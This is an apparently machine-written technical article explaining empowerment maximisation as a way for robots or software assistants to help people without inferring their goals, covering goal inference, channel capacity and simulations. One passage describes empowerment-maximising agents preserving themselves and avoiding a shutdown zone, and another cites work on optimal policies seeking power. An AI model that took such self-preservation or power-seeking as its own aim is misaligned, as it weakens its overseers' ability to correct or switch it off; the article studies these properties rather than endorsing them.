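# Empowerment maximisation as a way to assist people without modelling their goals

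## The problem of helping someone whose goal is unknown

Empowerment maximisation is a way for an artificial assistant to help a person without first estimating what they want. The assistant, which may be a robot, a game character or a piece of software, chooses its actions so that the person could have more influence over what happens next. The approach came from information theory and research on what could motivate a robot that has no task. The main alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant watches the person, works out their goal and then helps them achieve it. Goal inference is more developed, and the case for empowerment starts from the situations where goal inference fails.

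*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulates a person on a grid with heavy blocks on the neighbouring squares. The person cannot move the blocks, but a robot can push any block onto a free square next to it. The robot can see where the person and the blocks are, but not which square the person is trying to reach. Clearing the north side helps a lot if the person is heading north but not much if they are heading south, and a careless robot may push a block onto the square the person wanted.

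### States, actions and rewards

Work on this problem mostly uses one mathematical frame, the Markov decision process. A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, here the positions of the person, the robot and the blocks. An action $a$ is a move open to whoever is deciding. The transition probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a machine's own estimate of these probabilities is its forward model. A reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for how good an action is in a state. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The usual aim is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward,

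$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that look for such a policy by trial and error, and it needs a reward to start from. The reward is easy to specify in chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is often unclear what reward would get a robot to clean a table. The block-moving robot falls between these two cases. Its reward has a simple form, say 1 whenever the person stands on the goal square, but the robot doesn't know which square that is.

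### Reading the goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of what someone did and finds the reward that their behaviour was maximising, a problem Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

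Behaviour does not pin the reward down, though. Take any function $h$ of the state and form

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}h(s')\,p(s'\mid s,a)-h(s).$$

Someone maximising $r_h$ behaves exactly like someone maximising $r$, so observing them in that environment can't show which reward they are maximising. The two rewards can lead to different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. This is a problem for an assistant, whose job is to change what the person's actions lead to. Solutions exist, such as observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments, but they all need extra data or assumptions.

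A robot that watches someone in the morning may learn that coffee is rewarding, but it should then help that person get coffee, not seek coffee for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses this by treating the problem as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The person and the robot act in a shared world and receive the same reward $R(s,a^{H},a^{R};\theta)$, which depends on a parameter $\theta$. The person knows $\theta$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot therefore always works for the person's reward, and it does better as it learns what that reward is.

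Sharing the reward also gives the person a reason to teach the robot, even when that means acting less efficiently. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person wants paperclips and staples, with a paperclip worth $\theta$ and a staple worth $1-\theta$. The person goes first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta=0.52$, a person acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects the person to act this way, and that began with every $\theta$ equally likely, would conclude that $\theta$ is above a half, 0.75 on average, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead made one of each, giving up 0.04, the robot would infer an even preference and make 50 of each, worth 50.

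How the robot interprets any one move depends on its assumptions about how the person chooses moves in general. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses a version of the problem in which the two players take turns and the robot sees the person's move before choosing its own. How the robot should update its belief after that move depends on the person's entire policy, including what the person would have done with a different goal. The robot cannot observe this policy, so someone has to supply a model of it.

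### The noisily rational person

The standard model is Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality: people usually choose what is better for them, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, slightly simplified, a person with reward $r$ who faces a set of options $\mathcal{C}$ picks option $c$ with probability

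$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how rational the person is. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Bayes' rule then turns an observed choice into a belief about the reward, $P(r\mid c)\propto P(c\mid r,\mathcal{C})\,P(r)$. Jeon and colleagues showed that the same method applies to much more than demonstrations. For instance, a person who switches a robot off has chosen "off" over doing nothing, which is evidence that what the robot was about to do was bad.

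Suppose the robot on the grid considers two possible goals, one square to the west and one to the east. A try in the right direction is worth 1 to the person, a try in the wrong direction is worth 0, and $\beta=1$. When the person tries to go west, the robot's belief in the western goal rises from 50% to 73%. It reaches 88% after a second try and 95% after a third, and the robot clears the west side. If the person did want to go west, this is close to the best help the robot could give.

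### Where the inference goes wrong

Now suppose the person wants a square to the north-west, which is not one of the robot's two candidate goals, and happens to try west first. The probabilities of the two candidates must add up to one, so each try still multiplies the odds in favour of "west" by $e$, and after three tries the robot is 95% sure of the wrong goal. It might well then move the western block to the north.

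In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this failure with a robot arm. In their example, a person pushes the arm down because cups should stay close to the table, but the robot's designers did not include height above the table among the things a person could care about. Tracking uncertainty over the candidate goals does not help, because it assumes that one of them is right. They propose estimating $\beta$ together with the goal. If the push looks unlikely under every candidate, the estimate of $\beta$ drops, and the robot can treat the push as something its candidate goals do not explain. This is an improvement, but it would not help the person on the grid, whose tries to the west fit the western goal perfectly well. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong candidate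 can explain much of a person's behaviour, and that exposing it then takes much more input from the person.

Even if the list of goals is complete, the model of the person may be wrong. Boltzmann rationality allows for random errors, but people's errors are systematic. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists framing effects, loss aversion and misjudged probabilities as examples. *Human irrationality* (Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, 2021) considers a short-sighted person who takes a small nearby reward because the large distant one lies beyond their planning range. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the distant reward cannot be much better. In the paper's simulations, the damage from assuming the wrong kind of irrationality was much greater than the differences between kinds of irrationality.

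A robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this error. In the extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst one available and updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. This kind of error is a serious risk when the person is shut in by blocks. If the robot fails to notice that the east side is blocked, it will mistake a move west for a preference.

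How much all this matters depends on how errors in the model carry over into errors about the goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one result in each direction:

- When actions are continuous, there is always some possible person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the assumed model, in every state, and whose inferred reward is nonetheless wildly off. The construction is contrived, because it distorts behaviour only at the exact actions that the robot happened to record.
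- Under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most $2/c$ times the average gap between model and behaviour, where $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. The condition says roughly that an option which loses appeal as a reward parameter rises does not win it back as the parameter rises further.

Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model came closer to how they actually played.

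So goal inference can still work with an imperfect model of people, and better models lead to better help. But the theorem assumes that the data identify the true reward and that this reward is among those considered. It does not cover a person whose goal is missing from the list, and Du and colleagues measured failures of that kind on their grid.

### Actions as causes

So far, we have treated the person's actions as evidence about a goal. Actions also affect the world, and we can ask how much the person is able to affect it. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) describes an agent as a loop. At time $t$, the agent's sensors are in state $S_t$ and it takes action $A_t$. The action changes the rest of the world, which then sets the next sensor state $S_{t+1}$. The path from $A_t$ to $S_{t+1}$ works like a telephone line, where some of what the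 agent puts in at one end comes out at the other.

Information theory has a unit for this. The entropy of a variable $Y$, $H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, measures in bits how uncertain its value is. Mutual information is the average reduction in that uncertainty when one learns $X$:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Its value depends partly on the line and partly on how the sender happens to use it. Channel capacity removes the second dependence by taking the best possible use:

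$$C(X\to Y)=\max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Take a person with only two actions, west and east, who afterwards sees which square they are on.

| Situation | Mutual information, both moves equally likely | Mutual information, west 9 times in 10 | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides clear | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Slippery floor: 1 move in 10 goes the opposite way | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.53 bits |
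| Blocks on both sides | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The middle column describes a person with a strong habit of going west. The habit lowers the mutual information but not the capacity, because the person could still have gone east. Capacity measures potential influence, whether or not anyone uses it. Somewhat counterintuitively, a block on the east side alone leaves the capacity at 1 bit, because the person can still either move west or stay put, and can tell the two outcomes apart. If the person can also choose to stand still, removing that block raises the capacity from 1 bit to $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits.

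### Motives that need no task

The idea of giving a machine such a quantity to pursue comes from work on intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines it as doing something "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". A student who does homework out of interest, rather than for the grade, is intrinsically motivated. The concept goes back to experiments in which animals explored and played without reward. In Ryan and Deci's account, intrinsic motivation draws on needs for competence and autonomy, and feeling competent does not strengthen it unless people also feel that their behaviour is their own.

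Intrinsic motivation is attractive for robots because it works before anyone has specified a task. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan sorted the computational versions into classes, two of which matter here. Knowledge-based motives concern how well an agent can model its surroundings. One example, described in *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, is a reward proportional to the improvement in the agent's predictions, which is roughly what people mean by artificial curiosity. Competence-based motives concern what an agent can do, which *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* describes as its ability to modify the world through action. Many of these motives measure success at particular goals.

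The drive for control is a competence-based motive, though it needs no particular goals. Salge and Polani group empowerment with the motives for personal causation and self-determination, and note that most other computational motives have more to do with resolving surprise. For example, a curious robot among the blocks would push them about until it could predict how they slide, and then stop. A robot motivated by control would learn the same facts but continue to keep its own way out clear.

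The proposal is for a robot to apply this motive to someone else. The robot values the person's potential influence, meaning the channel capacity from the person's possible actions to what the person later perceives, and chooses its own actions to increase it. On the grid, it would move blocks away from the person because this puts more squares within reach, whichever of them the person has in mind. The calculation needs a forward model and some account of what the person can do and perceive. It does not use a list of goals, which could be incomplete, or treat the person's moves as evidence of a preference. Du and colleagues describe the robot's role as clearing a path so that people can reach their goals on their own.

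## Empowerment as potential influence

An assistant that works to increase a person's influence needs a way to measure it. The measure, empowerment, comes from research on single agents with nobody to assist. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as the information-theoretic capacity of the channel that an agent acts through. They wanted a utility function that designers would not have to rework for every new case.

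Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, point out that a bacterium has more options when there is more sugar around it, as does a chimpanzee with a higher rank in its group or a person with more money in the bank. Players of board games already use a crude version of this idea. In Othello, it usually helps to have many legal moves, whatever the player plans to do with them. But counting moves is misleading if several have the same effect or if their effects are uncertain, and empowerment corrects for both problems.

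### The definition

For a single action, the empowerment of an agent in state $s$ is

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)=\max_{p(a)}\sum_{a}p(a)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s'\mid s,a')}.$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action and $S'$ is the sensor reading that follows. The forward model supplies $p(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability of reading $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The denominator is the overall probability of reading $s'$ when the agent draws its actions from the distribution $p(a)$. The logarithm therefore compares the probability of a reading after a particular action with its overall probability. The maximum is taken over every possible $p(a)$.

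For a horizon of $n$ steps, a sequence of actions takes the place of the single action, and only the sensor reading after the last one counts:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;S_n\mid s).$$

The probabilities have to describe what actions cause, not just what tends to accompany them. Umbrellas and wet pavements share information because people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella doesn't wet the pavement. Klyubin and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining that an independent random source picks the actions. They compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

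### Counting outcomes on a grid

If every action has exactly one outcome, knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the outcome. Then $H(S'\mid A)=0$, and the mutual information is simply $H(S')$. Entropy is largest when all possible values are equally likely, which the agent can arrange by picking one action for each outcome and choosing evenly among them. So in a deterministic world

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\log_2 K,$$

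where $K$ is the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about.

In one example, a person on a large grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, and perceives only which cell they are on.

| Position | Cells after one step | Empowerment | Cells after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
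| Walls on all four sides | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

The 25 two-step sequences lead to at most 13 different cells, since some, such as north-then-east and east-then-north, end in the same cell. When walls surround the person on all four sides, all 25 sequences are still available, but each leaves the person in the same cell.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes the same calculation for a 10 × 10 maze with five-step sequences. The values ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to between 11 and 46 reachable cells. Although the calculation covers only five steps, cells with high empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to all other cells. This relationship won't hold in every world, because a world can change completely just beyond the horizon of the calculation. The paper doesn't establish when such a local score tracks a global property.

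### Adding noise

Suppose a two-way switch controls a lamp, and one time in ten the lamp does the opposite of what it should. The person's empowerment is 0.53 bits, as on the slippery floor. If they use both positions equally often, $H(S')=1$ bit, but $-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47$ bits of uncertainty about the lamp remain once we know the switch's position. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, interpret empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of outcomes an agent can induce. For this switch the effective number is $2^{0.53}\approx 1.44$, compared with 2 for a switch that works and 1 for a switch that does nothing.

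If we replace the switch with a panel of buttons, where pressing any button lights one of eight lamps at random, the outcome has an entropy of 3 bits. The uncertainty is still 3 bits after we learn which button the person pressed, so the empowerment is 0, regardless of the number of lamps.

Assuming that all actions are equally likely, instead of maximising over action distributions, can understate an agent's influence. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. Choosing uniformly gives about 0.08 bits, while the capacity is 1 bit. The problem gets worse with longer horizons if the world contains a trap, a state the agent cannot leave. In a small example, most of the 32 five-step action sequences ended in the trap. From a state with two distinct choices, the effective number of outcomes under uniform choice fell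 from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five. It stayed at 2 when calculated from the capacity, because the maximisation can give the sequences that end in the trap little or no weight.

### Having an option without taking it

The distribution that attains the maximum is not how the agent behaves. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call it a device for scoring a state, as opposed to a model of what the person will do. (Putting the person's real behaviour in place of the maximum gives a different quantity, effective empowerment.)

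An agent that maximises its empowerment uses the scores in a second step. The usual rule is greedy: for each available action, compute the expected empowerment of the next state, and take the action for which it is highest,

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{E}_n(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a\big].$$

Salge and Polani illustrate the difference with a cliff. An agent at the top could jump and reach a state that no other action leads to, so having that option raises the cliff top's score. At the bottom, the agent would be broken or face a long climb, so that state scores low. The agent therefore stays at the top, where it can still jump. If its movements are noisy, it also keeps a short distance from the edge.

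When an assistant maximises human empowerment, the maximisation inside $\mathfrak{E}_n$ is over what the person could do, while the one in the greedy rule is over what the assistant can do.

### Sensors, horizon and feedback

The formula is the same for every agent, but someone has to choose what goes into it, and the choice of sensors determines which effects count. Salge and colleagues report a grid experiment with a box in the middle. If the agent could push the box and perceive where it was, empowerment was highest near the box, because routes that ended on the same cell could leave the box in different places. If the agent could push the box but not perceive it, empowerment was the same everywhere, as though there were no box. An immovable box lowered empowerment nearby because it was in the way, whether or not the agent could perceive it.

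*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents the sensor as a matrix that selects which components of the future state the agent seeks to control. An assistant must make the same choice when it models a person. If its model of the person's senses leaves out temperature, control of the thermostat adds nothing to the empowerment it calculates for them.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its current situation. A reliable switch gives 1 bit of empowerment to someone who knows which way round it is wired. If both wirings are equally likely and the person can't tell which is in place, each position turns the lamp on half the time, and the empowerment is 0. Klyubin and colleagues found a similar effect with Sony's AIBO robot dog, which could tilt its head and measure the distance to whatever was in front of it. The calculated empowerment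 was higher when they took into account whether a book stood there.

The horizon sets how many steps ahead an agent's effects are counted. With a horizon of one step, a person in the middle of a 3 × 3 room scores 2.32 bits, the same as in an open field. With two steps, the scores differ because the person can reach 9 cells in the room and 13 in the field. But a longer horizon isn't always more informative. With 100 steps, the agent in the 10 × 10 maze could reach every cell from every other cell, and its empowerment would be $\log_2 100\approx 6.64$ bits everywhere. An agent that can do everything from anywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another, a problem Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

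The $n$-step definition above is open-loop, meaning that the agent chooses the whole action sequence in advance and can't adjust it to what it observes along the way. Suppose a coin toss during the first step decides how a lamp's switch is wired, the person can see the result, and only the lamp's state after the second step counts. A person who must choose both actions beforehand has 0 bits of influence over the lamp, while one who can check the result before using the switch has 1 bit.

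People do look, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop version, in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far:

$$\max\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;S_t\mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1}).$$

Closed-loop empowerment measures influence over the whole path of states, and is never smaller than the open-loop value for the final state. Most early work used open-loop sequences because they are much easier to compute. Salge and colleagues expected the difference between the two values to be small in most scenarios.

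### Reachable states, entropy and average reward

In a deterministic world, empowerment equals both the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach and the entropy of its possible outcomes. These quantities differ when there is noise, because empowerment subtracts the part of the entropy that the person's actions don't control. The panel of random lamps has eight reachable outcomes and 3 bits of entropy, so an assistant that maximised either quantity could do so by making the person's surroundings more random instead of helping them.

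A closer relative comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, who define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, which they write as POWER, takes many possible reward functions $R$ and asks how well an agent starting from $s$ could do on each:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

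Here $V^*_R$ is the largest discounted total reward any policy can achieve. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent does not control where it starts, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The table compares the measures over a single step. For POWER, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is close to 0, so only the next state matters.

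| Situation | Reachable outcomes | Largest entropy of outcomes | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open cell on the grid | 5 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.83 |
| Switch that misfires 1 time in 10 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.63 |
| Eight lamps, lit at random | 8 | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Walls on all four sides | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.50 |

Empowerment and POWER rank these four situations in the same order, but their rankings can differ over several steps. Turner and colleagues construct two small networks of states that have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over its path. The difference is like that between a set menu, where the choice of starter fixes the dessert, and ordering à la carte. Suppose there are two starters and two desserts. Under both arrangements, the diner can end up with either of two plates at each course, so empowerment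 is 1 bit at either horizon. But à la carte allows four meals and the set menu only two, and POWER reflects this difference because a diner may care about both courses. In another of their networks, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is even or odd, so it does not converge as the horizon grows.

Turner and colleagues concede that measuring influence over whole trajectories might deal with such cases. The closed-loop version deals with this one, giving 2 bits for à la carte and 1 bit for the set menu.

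POWER depends on a freely chosen distribution of reward functions. If only one state ever carries a reward, that state has maximal POWER even if it is a dead end. Empowerment needs no such distribution, but the choice of sensors has a partly similar effect because it also determines which differences between outcomes matter.

Both measures can also count abilities that people don't really have. There is a policy under which a person buys the winning lottery ticket, but as Turner and colleagues observe, it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win. Empowerment has the same flaw if it is calculated with the winning number already fixed, because the choice of ticket can then produce two outcomes, winning and losing, which makes 1 bit. Calculated from what the buyer knows, empowerment is 0 because every ticket has the same tiny chance of winning. Turner and colleagues use a similar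 remedy, replacing the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about.

### Computing the capacity

In a deterministic world, a program can simply count outcomes. With noise it has to search for the best $p(a)$, usually with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It works as follows:

1. Give every action (or action sequence) the same probability.
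2. For each action, compute how much its outcomes differ from the average outcome:
$$d(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s'\mid s,a')}.$$
3. Multiply each $p(a)$ by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
4. Recompute $d(a)$ and estimate the empowerment as $\sum_a p(a)\,d(a)$. Go back to step 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For example, suppose two actions both lead west and a third leads east. If the agent picks each action with equal probability, it goes west two times in three. Each western action gets $d=\log_2 1.5\approx 0.58$ and the eastern one gets $d=\log_2 3\approx 1.58$, so the average is 0.92 bits. Step 3 multiplies the western probabilities by 1.5 and the eastern one by 3. After rescaling they are ¼, ¼ and ½, so west and east are equally likely and the estimate is the correct 1 bit. Noisy problems generally take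 more rounds.

Empowerment is difficult to compute because there are so many possible action sequences. Five actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps and almost 9.8 million over ten. Each round of the calculation compares every sequence with every other one, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. Jung and colleagues reduced that number by holding each action constant for several simulation steps. Another approach extends only the sequences that contribute most to empowerment. For deterministic worlds, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) introduced a method that samples sequences sparsely.

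If quantities such as angles and speeds are continuous and free of noise, an agent could encode unlimited information in the decimals of a single number, and its empowerment would be infinite. Dividing the values into bins avoids this, but can produce artefacts. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time along a line, with its position rounded to the nearest whole number. It looks more empowered at 1.5 than at 1.0 only because 1.5 lies on the border between two bins.

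There are three main alternatives:

- **Sampling.** Jung and colleagues draw random outcomes for each action sequence from a model with built-in noise, and use them to approximate $d(a)$. The method copes with complicated dynamics but is slow.
- **Gaussian estimates.** If the outcome is roughly a linear function of the action plus Gaussian noise, the channel splits into independent parts, with capacity $\sum_i \tfrac12\log_2(1+g_iP_i)$. Here $g_i$ is the strength of part $i$ relative to the noise and $P_i$ is the power the agent puts into it. A procedure called water-filling spends a limited power budget on the strongest part first, and turns to the next when returns diminish. This is fast, but the linear approximation can blur abrupt changes, such as a box coming within reach.
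- **Variational estimates.** A neural network $q$ learns to guess the action from the outcome. The average of $\log_2 q(a\mid s,s')-\log_2 p(a\mid s)$ can never exceed the true mutual information, so training the network and the action distribution to increase it gives a lower bound on empowerment. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) lists methods of this kind for both open-loop and closed-loop empowerment. A poor guesser makes the agent look less empowered than it is.

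Du and colleagues used an even cheaper stand-in for their assistant, the variance of the places a person might end up.

Most of these methods depend on a forward model, though at least one variational method does not need one. Uncertainty in the model about an action's effects acts like noise and lowers the empowerment estimate. The agent then has to find out whether a situation is uncontrollable or just unfamiliar.

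### Agents that maximise their own empowerment

The best-known demonstrations involve balancing. Klyubin and colleagues simulated a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and its sensor registered the angle of the pole. At each moment, the agent chose the push that led to the higher ten-step empowerment. This kept the pole upright, although nobody had given the agent that goal. Different pushes lead to different angles when the pole is near vertical, but beyond a critical tilt the pole falls whatever the agent does, so empowerment is zero.

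Jung and colleagues tried harder problems, starting with a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. With three-step empowerment, the agent swung it up and held it there in almost the same way as a controller optimised for that task. Maximising empowerment also kept a simulated bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions and brought a two-part gymnast into a handstand. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017), a policy trained with a variational estimate of empowerment also reliably swung up a pendulum. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) used a linear approximation to stabilise single, double and cart-mounted pendulums without external reward.

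These agents had no reward for balancing, but their designers' choices affected the result. Jung and colleagues picked the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect in each task, and set the noise by trial and error. Their gymnast also had a ready-made "balance" action, taken from a controller built for the handstand. Salge and colleagues found that a pendulum with a larger power budget could come to rest hanging down, because a strong motor can move it from there to whatever positions are needed. So upright is the most empowered position only for some motors and settings. More generally, an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out the state someone wants if that state is not highly empowered.

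Empowerment can also pick out useful places in a less physical task. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid. It was generally high in the centre and low in the corners, but it also rose around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, around their destination, because picking someone up or dropping them off gives the taxi an extra way to change its environment. A taxi driver has to visit both places, though the calculation included no reward for deliveries.

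Self-preservation follows from the definition. A fallen bicycle or a destroyed robot ends up in the same state whatever action it takes, so its empowerment is zero, and the designer doesn't need to add a penalty for dying. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Christoph Salge describes game agents with this motive jumping out of the way of projectiles and avoiding holes.

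Other agents are a source of noise. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, found that interacting with an unpredictable agent lowers one's own empowerment, and that maximising empowerment was enough to make an agent avoid collisions. Salge and Polani also simulated a robot with a safety mechanism that switches it off when a person comes too close. The robot's empowerment was zero within the shutdown distance and low just beyond it. Better predictions of where the person was heading let the robot keep high empowerment closer to them, on the side they were moving away from. But maximising empowerment doesn't draw such a robot towards people unless its model includes something they can do for it, such as repairs. Otherwise, Salge and Polani expect that it would probably drift away over time.

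## Acting for a partner's empowerment: game companions and robots

A robot that maximises its own empowerment protects itself but has no reason to protect anyone else. In theory, scoring each state by the person's empowerment instead of the robot's is a small change that turns it into an assistant.

There is some evidence that people are better off with more empowerment. Salge and Polani cite a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

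To calculate that score, the robot has to pick out the person from its surroundings and model their actions and senses. Salge and Polani admit that this is difficult, but point out that a robot could reuse the same model in many situations.

### Three channels for three laws

Salge and Polani extend the loop of sensing and acting to two agents. The person has their own sensor state $S^h_t$ and action $A^h_t$ alongside the robot's $S_t$ and $A_t$, and both act on the same world. The robot can therefore calculate the capacity of several channels:

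$$\mathfrak{E}^{\text{robot}}=C(A\to S),\qquad \mathfrak{E}^{\text{human}}=C(A^h\to S^h),\qquad \mathfrak{E}^{\text{transfer}}=C(A^h\to S).$$

Here $A$ and $A^h$ are sequences of actions up to the horizon, and $S$ and $S^h$ are what each agent perceives at the end. Transfer empowerment measures how much one agent could affect what another perceives, in this case how much the person could affect what the robot perceives.

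The three quantities are meant as substitutes for the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov introduced in a 1942 short story.

| Asimov's law, in brief | Substitute | Behaviour it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| First: do not injure people or let them come to harm | Human empowerment | The robot keeps the person able to act |
| Second: obey people, unless this breaks the First Law | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The robot stays within the person's influence and responds reliably |
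| Third: protect yourself, unless this breaks the other two | Robot empowerment | The robot avoids damage and getting stuck |

Salge and Polani wanted to avoid rules in natural language because robots could not interpret them and people disagree about what counts as harm. Language models have since weakened the first objection, but not the second. Empowerment is a channel capacity, so it is at least well defined once someone has specified the actions, sensors and horizon.

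The match with Asimov's laws is loose, and Salge and Polani don't present it as a complete account of ethical behaviour. Death reduces a person's empowerment to zero, and imprisonment or paralysis greatly reduces it, so a robot that maximises human empowerment has a reason to prevent all three. But a painful injury that leaves someone's movements and senses intact does not lower their empowerment.

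### What the robot does in simulation

The simulations take place in a room with obstacles. The person and the robot each sense only their own position. Salge and Polani calculated one of the three quantities for every place where the robot could stand and drew the results as a map.

In the simulation for human empowerment, a laser beam stops the person from crossing part of the room. The robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands near the right-hand wall and blocks the beam, because the person can then move past the barrier. It is low when the robot stands right next to the person, in their way. If the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference. Blocking the beam also has no advantage when the person is too far away to cross it within the horizon, so the robot would not move to block it in advance for someone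 on their way.

For transfer empowerment, Salge and Polani return to the robot that shuts down when a person comes too close. Near the shutdown distance, the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it or let it carry on by stepping away. Transfer empowerment is therefore slightly higher in a ring around the person. The robot's own empowerment begins to fall in the same ring, because the person gains the control that the robot loses.

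In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person. Transfer empowerment is now high wherever the robot has a clear view of the person and is far enough away not to shut down. Salge and Polani call this "operational proximity". The robot may be across the room, but it is close in the sense that the person can affect it.

Transfer empowerment rewards the robot for reacting consistently, whatever the reaction is. Suppose a person can wave left or right, and the robot then steps to one side. If it always steps the way the person waved, transfer empowerment is 1 bit, and occasional mistakes lower the value. A robot that always steps the opposite way also scores 1 bit. Salge and Polani accept this, since a person could learn how the robot reacts and use their own movements as simple gestures to direct it. But transfer empowerment doesn't measure obedience,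 because it doesn't distinguish a robot that carries out an order from one that reliably does something else.

### Which way the influence should run

Transfer empowerment is added because a robot that maximises only its own empowerment may stay away from the person it is supposed to help. Salge and Polani describe a physical robot that Leu and colleagues built in 2013 to follow a person while keeping its own empowerment high. It kept clear of walls, but it also avoided a narrow passage that separated it from the person. Maximising human empowerment as well doesn't solve this problem when the robot is too far away to affect the person.

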